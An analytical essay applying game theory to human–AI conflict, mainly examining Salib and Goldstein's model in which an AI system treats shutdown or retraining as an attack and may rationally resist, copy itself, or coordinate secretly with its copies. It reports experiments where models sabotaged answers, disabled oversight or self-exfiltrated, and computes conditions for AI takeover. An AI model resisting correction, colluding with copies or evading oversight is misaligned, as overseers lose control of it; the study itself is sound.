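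Both definitions keep outsiders' strategies fixed while a group moves, and this assumption affects whether a pair gains by leaving All-Hold. If the excluded player can respond in time, each member of the pair ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would get by holding. The pair gains only if its move is hidden, is too quick to answer, or leaves the third player unable to respond.

### When AI copies count as one player

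Most models of conflict between humans and AI have only two players. Salib and Goldstein follow the custom in models of war of treating a state as one player. In a footnote, they leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that the first human-level system might be a single actor even if it ran as millions of copies, if the copies had identical goals and could coordinate. They add that this system might crowd out investment in others.

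Agents have identical goals only if they want the same outcome. Two copies of an AI system that want the same theorem proved, and don't care which of them proves it, meet this condition. If each copy wants to keep itself running, their goals match only in wording, and they are rivals when there is computing power for just one of them.

Even copies that want the same outcome may fail to act together. Suppose that humans hold, and that each of the two AI copies in the three-player game cares about their combined payoff. This total is 6 if both join, 4 if both hold and 3 if only one joins. Both holding is still a strict equilibrium, because a copy that joins alone lowers the total from 4 to 3. With shared goals, the copies are playing a stag hunt, and they still need some way to coordinate.

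If the two AI systems can also coordinate, they become one player, which changes the game. The second number in each cell below is their average payoff, and stars again mark best responses.

| Two AI systems as one player | Both AI systems hold | Both AI systems join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans hold | 2★, 2 | 0, 3★ |
| Humans join | 1, 2★ | 1★, 1 |

(The AI player could also have one system join and the other hold, but that averages 1.5 whatever humans do, less than the 2 it gets for certain by having both hold.)

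No cell has two stars, so All-Hold is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is mixed, with humans holding half the time and the AI systems joining half the time. The AI systems' ability to act as one therefore halves humans' expected payoff, from 2 in All-Hold to 1, and leaves each AI system's unchanged at 2. These payoffs are only an illustration, but they show that the number of players matters, because the peaceful strict equilibrium that exists with three players disappears with two, even though the actions and payoffs are the same.

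Copies of an AI system could also gain by coordinating in secret. Moreno and Wooders analyse a three-player version of matching pennies in which two players win a penny each if all three coins match, and the third player loses two. Otherwise the two lose a penny each and the third wins two. If all three players randomise independently, the coins match a quarter of the time, and the two lose half a penny each on average. If the two always show the same side, chosen by a coin toss that the third player can't see, they match the third player half the time and break even. The third player's average winnings fall from one penny to nothing. Copies that started with the same secret random number could do this without exchanging messages.

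Humans don't easily meet the conditions for being treated as one player. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI system keeps the benefit, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on other people. What is best for the company may therefore not be best for humanity.

### Programs that read each other

Copies that can read one another's code have an unusually direct way to bind themselves. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a game in which each player submits a computer program that chooses an action after reading the other player's program. (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.) For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed this program:

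If the other program's text is identical to this one's, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

If both players submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. This pair of programs is therefore a strict equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. It is also a strong equilibrium, because no outcome gives both players more than 3.

Two programs that always defect still form a Nash equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a player who switches alone to Tennenholtz's program still gets 1. Mutual defection also stops being coalition-proof, because the joint move to cooperation is now self-enforcing. If both players switch to Tennenholtz's program, neither can gain by switching again, since the programs read each other's code.

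Tennenholtz proved a general version for any finite number of players. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point can result from a program equilibrium. The programs carry out the agreed strategies if all their texts match. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player.

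In the game with humans and two AI systems, each player's threat point is 1. Suppose all three submit a program that holds if all the program texts are identical and joins otherwise. A lone deviator then faces two joiners and gets at most 1. Two deviators face one joiner and can get at most 4 between them, so they can't both get more than 2. All three together can get at most 6. The programs therefore make all-Hold a strong equilibrium, although the original game had none.

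But the two AI systems could instead submit programs that join if their texts match and hold otherwise. If humans hold, the AI systems get 3 each and humans get 0, so the technique protects only those who take part in it. Humans can't submit themselves as code, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that program games can also model institutions that are transparent to each other.

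The same paper calls Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. If one program has an extra space, the texts differ, and two players who both want to cooperate end up defecting. Exact copies of an AI system would pass the comparison automatically, but copies with different instructions or memories might not, depending on what counts as part of the program. Each player also has to know that the program it reads is the one that will act.

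In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a less fragile program, which can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own as long as they behave suitably. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies that choice. Someone who submits a program that always defects gets 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.2, far below the 3 available from cooperating.

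### Berge equilibrium

Cooperation can also follow from different motives. In a Berge equilibrium, the other players cannot raise any player's payoff by changing their strategies while that player keeps its own. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, credit the idea to Claude Berge in 1957 and its formal definition to Zhukovskii in 1985. They interpret the equilibrium as the result of altruism, with each player doing what is best for the others.

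The Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the two players' payoffs swapped in every cell. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row's swapped payoff is 3 or 5 from cooperating and 0 or 1 from defecting, so cooperation is dominant and mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. People do sometimes act to benefit the other player. Colman and colleagues describe an experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which participants knew that the other player had already defected. The experimenters had led some participants to feel empathy for that player, and 45% of them cooperated anyway, compared with none in a control group.

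Altruism doesn't always help both sides. Suppose each of two players can give up something worth 2 to itself and only 1 to the other. Two altruists would both give, and each would end up 1 worse off than if they were both selfish and kept what they had.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, apply Berge equilibrium to humans and advanced AI. They argue that this equilibrium would require each side to know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to serve its interests, and be able to detect and penalise defection. In their view, current AI development meets none of these conditions. Even developers can't reliably tell what an AI system's goals are, and AI systems have no reason to think that humans are maximising AI welfare and no way to deal with humans who defect.

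If one player is altruistic and the other is selfish, the selfish player gets 5 and the altruistic player gets 0. Berge equilibrium therefore explains cooperation only between players who already care about each other's payoffs, and it gives a selfish player no reason to start cooperating.

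## Conflict between humans and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma

Under current law, an AI system is its maker's property, and its owner may copy, retrain or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein ask what would happen under these rules if an AI system had goals of its own and some chance of resisting. They call this situation the "state of nature" because the law gives the AI system neither rights nor duties. They model it as a game in which humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack or ignore the other.

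| State of nature | AI systems ignore | AI systems attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans ignore | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000★ |
| Humans attack | 5,000★, 0 | 1,000★, 1,000★ |

These are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so the proof for mutual defection applies unchanged. Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, and mutual attack is the only equilibrium. This equilibrium is strict because either side would lose 1,000 by stopping alone.

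Mutual attack has the lowest total payoff, 2,000, compared with 5,000 for a one-sided attack and 6,000 for peace. Salib and Goldstein also call it the worst possible result for everyone involved, but each side's worst payoff is 0, which it gets when only the other side attacks.

A human attack is anything people do to keep an AI system from pursuing its goals, including nonviolent acts such as shutting it down, retraining it or keeping it under total control. An AI attack is any strategy that might keep humans from pursuing their goals. A side that ignores the other just pursues its own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides would design their attacks to disempower the other permanently, because an opponent that survived could regroup and strike back. For example, an AI system that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from many other people.

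### The premises

The argument applies only to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have at least moderate power.

Conflicting goals can arise because developers don't write goals into an AI system directly. They reward behaviour during training, and the system may learn a goal that fits the rewards but not the developers' intentions. Developers rewarded one system for hitting balloons along the course of a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same balloons instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them in a version without monsters. Salib and Goldstein expect more capable systems to pick up unintended goals too. Such systems would compete with people for resources and would have a reason to avoid shutdown, since a system that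 isn't running can't achieve any goal.

There is some experimental evidence of such resistance. In tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms for overseeing them, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. At least one of the studies looked at goals that the models had received in their instructions. It is therefore evidence of what a system might do to protect a goal, but not of which goals future systems will have. (Conflict is possible even if alignment succeeds. If two hostile groups each align an AI system to their own interests, the systems will be in conflict because their owners are.)

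Strategic reasoning means anticipating what others will decide and planning around it. Salib and Goldstein cite CICERO, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy and has formed and then broken alliances with human players. A system that can't reason strategically might not see a shutdown coming or prepare for it. With the payoffs in the table, though, an AI system doesn't need to predict what humans will do, because attacking is its dominant strategy.

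Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three classes by power:

- Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its interests conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein put the systems that existed when they wrote in this class.
- A moderate-power system is roughly human-level, with wide margins in both directions. It has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict could also go badly for it.
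- A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. It might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

Their model covers the moderate class, which they expect to be the most common in the short and medium term. They add that even a superintelligent system might not count as high-power if people still had something valuable to offer it.

The payoffs follow from four further assumptions: an attacker can gain by taking resources that the other side would have used, attacks destroy some of the world's resources, attacking is better than being attacked and having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one attack does.

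All four assumptions are plausible, but they don't guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone attacker gets only 2,500 and the other payoffs stay the same. The assumptions still hold, since the attacker seizes something, the attack destroys resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and mutual attack has the lowest total payoff. Yet neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. A prisoner's dilemma requires two stronger conditions: attacking a peaceful opponent must yield a higher payoff than peace, and fighting an attacker must yield a higher payoff than submitting.

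The last premise is that neither side can make a credible promise of peace. Both have a reason to agree to peace, since they prefer it to mutual attack. But if one side broke the agreement and won, nobody would be left to enforce it in court. Salib and Goldstein think that a contract against war would not help for this reason, though contracts for ordinary trade still could.

### Other payoffs, other games

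Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. They also consider a version in which a lone attacker gets 3,999, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes if that payoff falls below 3,000, or if mutual attack becomes worse than being attacked:

| Game | Attacking alone | Peace | Mutual attack | Being attacked | Equilibria without randomising |
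| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Mutual attack |
| Stag hunt | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Peace; mutual attack |
| Chicken | 5,000 | 3,000 | −500 | 0 | One side attacks and the other submits |

In the stag hunt, a side that thinks the other will attack with probability *a* expects a payoff of 1,000*a* + 2,500(1 − *a*) from attacking and 3,000(1 − *a*) from holding back. Attacking is better if *a* is above one third, so two sides that both prefer peace can still fight if each thinks the other's probability of attacking is above that level.

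In chicken, war is so destructive that surrendering to an attacker is better than fighting back. This might be the right model if a conflict would ruin the planet or the computing infrastructure that AI systems run on. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each side attacks with probability 80%, so the chance of mutual attack is 64%. Making war worse removes mutual attack as a strict equilibrium but doesn't make peace an equilibrium.

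For peace to be an equilibrium, both sides must prefer it to attacking a peaceful opponent. Suppose humans rely on AI systems to run power grids and supply chains, so that shutting the AI systems down would leave humans with only 2,500. If AI systems would still get 5,000 from a one-sided attack, attacking remains dominant for them. Humans can see this and attack too, so mutual attack is again the only equilibrium. Each side must therefore depend on the other. AI systems might depend on people to maintain data centres and power stations, but better robots would weaken that dependence.

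Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that others could model the state of nature as a stag hunt or as chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies to many conflicts, including conflicts between people, and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. The second reason makes it a good test of a remedy, since a legal change that works in the hardest case may well work in easier ones. But it isn't evidence that humans and AI systems will face that case. Salib and Goldstein also mention that humans start with more resources, which might make being attacked even worse for AI systems than the table shows and so give them a stronger reason to fight back.

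### What an attack is worth

The value of an attack depends on its chance of success, the resources that survive it and its cost. If p is the chance of success, V the value of what survives and c the cost to the attacker, and a failed attack leaves the attacker with nothing, then attacking a peaceful opponent is worth

pV − c.

In the model, the world is worth 6,000 in peacetime. The attacker's payoff of 5,000 is consistent with an attack that always succeeds, destroys 1,000 of that value and does the attacker no other harm. The victim's payoff of 0 also suggests certain success, because a victim that sometimes repelled the attack would average more than 0. Certain success fits poorly with moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein define partly by the risk that all-out conflict carries. They include that risk among the disadvantages of attacking but don't give it a number.

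The order of the payoffs can survive a lower chance of success. Suppose that V is 5,000 and c is 500. An attack on a peaceful opponent then pays more than the 3,000 from peace if

5,000p − 500 > 3,000, or p > 70%.

Suppose also that a victim keeps its 3,000 whenever an attack fails. Its average payoff is then 3,000(1 − p), which is less than the 1,000 from mutual attack only if p is above two thirds. This makes the game very sensitive to p:

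- If p is 80%, attacking alone is worth 3,500 and being attacked is worth 600, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If p is 68%, the payoffs are 2,900 and 960, and the game is a stag hunt.
- If p is 60%, the payoffs are 2,500 and 1,200. Holding back is now dominant, and peace is the only equilibrium.

The chance of success an attacker needs for an attack to be profitable also depends on how much the attack destroys. If only 4,000 survives, the chance must be above 87.5%. If 3,500 or less survives, attacking a peaceful opponent is not worthwhile, even if the attack is certain to succeed.

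These calculations use a single value of p, but each side decides based on its own estimate. If the true chance is 60% and an AI system puts it at 80%, the system will expect to gain 500 by attacking. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats war as a failure of bargaining and lists disagreement about the chance of victory among the main causes of war. It argues that such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the war would be unprecedented and fought with new kinds of weapons.

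One can also read the power classes as rough ranges of p. A low-power system has almost no chance of success, so it gains nothing by resisting and humans can shut it down without a war. A high-power system is almost certain to succeed with few losses, so human threats hardly affect its choice. Between these extremes, peace may depend on whether an attack is 60% or 80% likely to succeed, and nobody can currently measure that for a future system.

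### Is shutdown an act of war?

Salib and Goldstein put shutting down an AI system, even as a routine replacement of an old version, in the same category as an attempt to destroy humanity, because shutdown, retraining and total control all stop the system from achieving its goal. The system therefore has much the same reason to resist in each case, even if nobody intends any violence. They also expect resistance to escalate. If a system tried to escape, the police, the government and much of the public would probably side with its owner, and the system would have to plan for a conflict with all of them.

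This is convincing for a system whose goals have nothing in common with its owner's, but the model is also meant to cover partial misalignment. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a company that would prefer a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% to one with a 40% overlap. If the company replaces the 40% system, the company will still pursue some of that system's goals, so the outcome isn't worth 0 by the system's standards.

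A simple extension of the model, in which each side counts a share s of the other's resources as its own, shows how much this could matter. If both sides attack, 2,000 remains, and each has an even chance of winning all of it. A one-sided attack is still worth 5,000 to the attacker, but it is now worth 5,000s to the victim. Peace is worth 3,000(1 + s) to each side, and mutual attack is worth 1,000(1 + s).

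| Overlap (s) | Attacking alone | Peace | Mutual attack | Being attacked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 5,000 | 4,200 | 1,400 | 2,000 | Chicken |
| 80% | 5,000 | 5,400 | 1,800 | 4,000 | Holding back is dominant |

Each side does better by submitting to an attack than by fighting back when the overlap exceeds 25%, and peace is better for each side than attacking alone when the overlap exceeds two thirds. At 40% overlap, an AI system that is sure its owner will attack does better by accepting shutdown than by fighting. Humans who are sure that the AI system will attack also do better by submitting, so a takeover without a war is an equilibrium too.

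Real goals may not overlap so neatly, and the overlap may not be the same from both sides. Still, the example shows that misalignment alone doesn't produce a prisoner's dilemma. In this version, the dilemma arises only if the goals are less than 25% aligned.

### Who acts for humanity?

Treating humanity as one player is another simplification. Salib and Goldstein follow the custom in models of war, and they also argue that law coordinates millions of people who would otherwise act separately. For example, if a company decides to shut down its AI system, courts, police and perhaps soldiers back the decision.

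This explains why an AI system might expect a united response, but the people who choose the first move may have different payoffs from humanity as a whole. A company that shuts down its best system could lose its market to a rival. Suppose that risk lowers the company's payoff from a one-sided attack to 2,000, while peace is still worth 3,000. If the AI system depends on the company's computers and staff, and would get only 1,500 by attacking, the game is a stag hunt. Once the system can run elsewhere, its payoff from attacking may rise to 5,000, which would make mutual attack the only equilibrium again, even though the company still prefers peace.

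A government would have different payoffs from a company. It has armed forces and emergency powers, but it may also rely on AI systems for defence and intelligence. If disabling them would leave it exposed to a rival state, it has less to gain by attacking the AI systems first. A prisoner's dilemma between "humans" and "AI systems" may therefore not describe the game any particular company or government faces.

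Companies, governments and AI systems also have more options than attacking and ignoring each other. A government could give an AI system a limited supply of computing power and increase it as the system kept to agreed rules. An AI system could make backups, or make itself so useful that people would lose a lot by removing it. If either side had a defensive move that was worth more than 1,000 against an attacker, mutual attack would no longer be an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein's assumption that attackers have the advantage makes such a move less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

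### The option of not building such systems

The model starts after dangerous AI systems exist, so humans can't choose not to build them. Salib and Goldstein accept that banning such systems until developers can make them safe might be wise if it were feasible. But they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers to a ban, and ask what the law could do if AI development continues.

Ahrenbach puts more weight on the earlier choice of whether to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. In *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War*, he argues that humans and an AGI would each have a reason to destroy the other to protect themselves, and concludes that the best move for now is not to build one. He admits that he hasn't proved that his equilibrium is the only one, and says the game wouldn't arise if developers could prove that a system was aligned,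 rather than just make alignment probable.

Adding this choice to Salib and Goldstein's game shows a tension between two of its simplifications. Suppose that people would get 3,000 without advanced AI, 10,000 from an aligned system, and 1,000 from a misaligned one, which would lead to mutual attack. If humanity acted as a single rational player, it would build the system only if the chance of alignment was above 2,000/9,000, or about 22%. Below that, it would refuse, and the state of nature game would never start.

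Separate companies and countries might build the system anyway. Each could hope to keep the profits or the military advantage while most of the danger fell on others. Each could also reason that if it held back, a rival would build the system and expose it to the same danger. The barriers that Salib and Goldstein describe result largely from this division. So humanity may have to be divided for the game to begin, although the model then treats it as united.

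*More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War* also points out that humans can make several moves before an AGI can respond, whereas in the state of nature game both sides choose at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma, moving first doesn't help if the payoffs stay the same, because even when humans visibly hold back, AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. In the stag hunt, visible restraint works because AI systems then get more from peace than from attacking. Early moves could also change the payoffs, for example by keeping AI systems dependent on people, or by limiting their power until developers understand their goals better.

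### Why penalties add no deterrence

Salib and Goldstein argue that a law punishing AI attacks wouldn't deter them in the state of nature, because AI systems already expect humans to shut them down. They compare this with the economist George Stigler's argument about capital punishment, that once someone faces the maximum penalty, the law has no harsher punishment to deter them from further crimes.

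Suppose the AI system's payoff of 1,000 from mutual attack is the average of an even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing. If the AI system wins, nobody can punish it. If it loses, humans shut it down, as they would have done if it hadn't resisted. A threat of shutdown therefore changes neither outcome, and the AI system still gets 1,000 on average by fighting and 0 by submitting.

The argument assumes that nothing is worse for an AI system than shutdown. That may not be true. Salib and Goldstein themselves mention a possible right against humans deliberately setting back an AI system's goal, and such treatment would be worse than shutdown by the system's own standards. In the even-odds example, a threat of this kind would deter resistance only if the punishment was worse than −2,000, because

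½ × 2,000 + ½ × (−2,000) = 0.

The AI system would also have to believe that humans would carry out the punishment after winning, when punishing it would use up resources and bring them no further benefit. The threat would not change human payoffs, so humans would still attack. Even a credible threat would therefore lead the AI system to submit rather than bring peace. An ordinary penalty could deter an AI system only if the system expected to keep something by behaving well, and under present law it has no reason to expect that.

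## Cooperation in repeated games, in theory and in experiments

In Salib and Goldstein's state of nature, each side chooses only once, so neither can punish the other later for attacking. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the threat of losing the other's cooperation can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium even if every round is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium people or AI systems will reach.

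### Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and the discount factor

Two simple plans for repeated play dominate the literature:

- Grim trigger, the plan that Nash described to Flood and Dresher, cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Whether these threats work depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one round later is worth now. Nash pointed out in the same comments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that discounting a game with no fixed end is equivalent to giving it a fixed chance of stopping after each round. A δ of 0.9 can therefore mean that there is always a 90% chance of another round, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. A payoff of x in every round is worth

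x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ).

Suppose both players use grim trigger. Each gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T at once and P in every later round, because the other player never cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

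The threshold is the one-off gain from defecting divided by the sum of that gain and R − P, the loss in each later round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Discount factor | Always cooperating with grim trigger | Always defecting against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

No other strategy can sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ than grim trigger can. A player can always get at least P by defecting, so no punishment can be harsher than grim trigger's.

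Tit-for-tat punishes defection less harshly than grim trigger and requires more patient players. Someone who defects once against it and then cooperates gets T, then S, then R in every later round. The player gains nothing by this if T + δS ≤ R + δR, so for tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium, δ must also be at least (T − R)/(R − S), or ⅔ with the usual payoffs. When δ is between 0.5 and ⅔, grim trigger is an equilibrium but tit-for-tat isn't.

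Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by 1,000, so they also give a threshold of 0.5. In their version where a lone attacker gets 3,999, the threshold falls to about one third. But the condition applies only if the victim can still retaliate, which an attack that permanently disempowers it would prevent.

### What the folk theorem allows

Cooperation in every round is only one of many equilibria. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anybody had published it, describes the payoffs that equilibria can produce. Like Tennenholtz's theorem about programs, it uses threat points, the lowest payoffs that players can be held to. If δ is close enough to 1, an equilibrium can produce any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its threat point.

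In the prisoner's dilemma each player's threat point is P, or 1. Suppose Column cooperates in every round, while Row defects in three rounds out of every five. Row averages (3 × 5 + 2 × 3)/5 = 4.2 and Column averages (2 × 3)/5 = 1.2. Suppose also that each threatens to defect permanently if the other departs from this pattern. A patient Column will then accept it, because refusing would bring only 1 a round. Repetition can therefore support unequal arrangements as well as equal cooperation.

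It can also support partial cooperation at a δ too low for full cooperation. Two players could take turns to exploit each other, so that each gets 0 and 5 in alternate rounds. The player whose turn it is to get 0 will accept it if

5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.25.

A threat deters only if the other player expects it to be carried out. In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a version of the folk theorem in which carrying out the threat is itself part of an equilibrium. Grim trigger meets this condition because, after a defection, both players defect for ever and neither gains by stopping alone. But both would gain by returning to cooperation together, and a player who expects this to happen may risk a defection.

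In nearly every case where players are patient enough for tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium, a player would rather not carry out its punishment. After a single defection, two players who both follow tit-for-tat take turns exploiting each other forever. The first victim would get 5 and 0 alternately by retaliating, and 3 in every round by overlooking the defection. Overlooking it is better when δ is above ⅔.

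### Why cooperation unravels when the last round is known

Now suppose both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 both defect, because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change what happens in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. In every equilibrium, both players defect in every round, and the result would be the same with a million rounds.

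Backward induction requires each player to be confident that the other will reason the same way, and that the other is confident of the same about them, and so on through 100 steps. Nash doubted that people could think back through a game that long, and wrote that they might play an "approximation" to an equilibrium instead. The approximation can be very close. Two players who both use grim trigger cooperate for all 100 rounds and get 300 points each. The most that either could get by changing strategy is 302, by defecting only in the last round. That gain averages 0.02 points a round, so cooperating through grim trigger is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.02 per round.

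Unravelling also depends on the one-shot game having a single equilibrium. If the final round has a good and a bad equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, players can agree to play the good one if everyone has cooperated until then and the bad one otherwise.

### Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, but a weak one

If the other player will defect in every round whatever happens, a player who cooperates loses P − S in that round and gains nothing later, for any δ. Two very patient players can therefore get 1 a round forever, even though they could get 3 by cooperating.

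Yet permanent defection is no longer a strict equilibrium, because another strategy can do equally well against it. Suspicious tit-for-tat, for example, defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a permanent defector, it defects in every round and earns the same payoff as permanent defection. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to cooperation, and a permanent defector never cooperates.

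Tit-for-tat is weak for the same reason. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who cooperates unconditionally earns as much as someone ready to retaliate, because there is never anything to retaliate against. The repeated game has no strict equilibrium, since under any pair of pure plans some situations never arise, and a player can change its plan for those situations without changing its payoff.

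This weakness is milder than the kind that occurs when P equals S. A player facing a permanent defector still lowers its payoff by cooperating in any round. The only changes that don't lower its payoff are to plans it never uses. Those plans can still matter a great deal in a population, because they determine what happens when a newcomer with a different strategy arrives.

### Drift

Suppose that members of a large population pair up at random and play a prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.9. The total payoffs to the strategy on the left are:

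| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against suspicious tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23.7 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 | 10 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a few unconditional cooperators earn 30 like everybody else. Selection doesn't act against them, so their share can rise or fall by chance, which biologists call drift. A defector who enters when their share is c earns 50c + 14(1 − c). This is more than 30 once c is above 4/9, or about 44%, and defection then begins to spread.

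Populations of defectors drift too. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns 10 among permanent defectors, the same as they earn, so its share can grow by chance. Once its share passes about 7%, a rare tit-for-tat player earns more than 10 on average and cooperation can start. Cooperation can also start without drift if cooperators tend to meet one another. A rare tit-for-tat player in the repeated game needs only about a 5% chance of meeting another, compared with more than a one-third chance for a rare cooperator in the one-shot game.

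*No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proves that the problem is general when δ is high enough. The proof uses two mutants. The first behaves just like the common strategy when the two meet, but does better than the common strategy against the second mutant. For example, tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. It earns 30 against tit-for-tat, the same as tit-for-tat earns against itself, so on its own its share of the population only drifts. But if a few suspicious tit-for-tat players keep appearing, tit-for-two-tats earns 27 against each of them by ignoring their opening defection, while tit-for-tat earns 23.7. Tit-for-two-tats then spreads at the expense of tit-for-tat.

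Occasional mistakes break these ties, because they make every situation arise sooner or later. Permanent defection becomes strict again, since cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 after any history and never affects the other player's next move. A version of grim trigger in which players also react to their own mistakes becomes strict too, if mistakes are rare and δ is clearly above 0.5, but cooperation under it doesn't last long. If each player makes a mistake in one round out of a hundred, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and neither player chooses to cooperate after that.

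### What groups can secure

With more than two players, cooperation must also be stable when groups of players change their strategies together. Aumann's theorem on acceptable payoffs shows that, in an infinitely repeated game, this depends on how much a coalition can secure when everyone outside it works against it.

In the three-player game between humans and two AI systems, all-Hold isn't a strong equilibrium of a single round, because two players who form an alliance get 3 each instead of 2. In the endless game, the excluded player can respond by joining in every later round. The pair can then get at most 4 in total per round, by both holding, so they can't both average more than 2. All-Hold is therefore a strong equilibrium of the endless game.

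That result relies on unlimited patience. Aumann's players care only about their average over infinitely many rounds, so an extra point in one round doesn't matter to them. It does matter when δ is below 1. The pair gets 3 each in the first round, and the excluded player can't push them both below 2 afterwards, because they can go back to holding. No δ below 1 therefore deters the pair, whereas a δ of at least 0.5 can deter a player from defecting alone in the prisoner's dilemma.

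### How people play

In Flood and Dresher's 1950 experiment, their colleagues Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, a mathematician, knew that they would play exactly 100 rounds. By backward induction they should never have cooperated, but both cooperated in 60 rounds, and both defected in only 14. Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects followed backward induction.

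Flood and Dresher saw their result as evidence against Nash's equilibrium. Nash replied that the result showed nothing about a single round, because the hundred linked rounds formed one large game.

Later experimenters made the end uncertain, typically by having a computer stop the match with a fixed probability after each round. Subjects then start again with a new partner, so that they can learn. In their 2018 survey of this work, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely and when mutual cooperation pays better, as the theory predicts. But cooperation often stayed low even when it was an equilibrium, and became common only when it was also a fairly safe choice. Most subjects' play fitted permanent defection, grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

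One way to measure safety is to suppose that the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or permanent defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is then the better reply if

½ × 3/(1 − δ) + ½ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ ½ × [5 + δ/(1 − δ)] + ½ × 1/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. Grim trigger is then the risk-dominant choice of the two. At a δ of 0.55, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who has no idea what to expect does better by defecting.

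### People against machines, and simulated people

Few experiments have put people and AI systems in the same repeated dilemma. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, recruited only ten people. Each played against a fixed strategy, against an opponent that switched strategies partway through, and against a language model that the researchers don't name. People took an average of 5.4 rounds to adjust to the switch, and the language model took 3.7.

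These results deserve little weight. Singh and colleagues conclude that people cooperated more than the model after a switch, but their table gives 62% for people and 67% for the model. They describe the model as slower to adapt than people in the introduction, but as faster in the results. Some of the payoffs also look too high. A player who cooperates in 78.5% of rounds can average at most 0.785 × 3 + 0.215 × 5 = 3.43, but the table gives such players 4.12, though the payoffs and cooperation rates might cover different rounds. Although the paper reports results for people, a checklist at the end states that the research used no human subjects.

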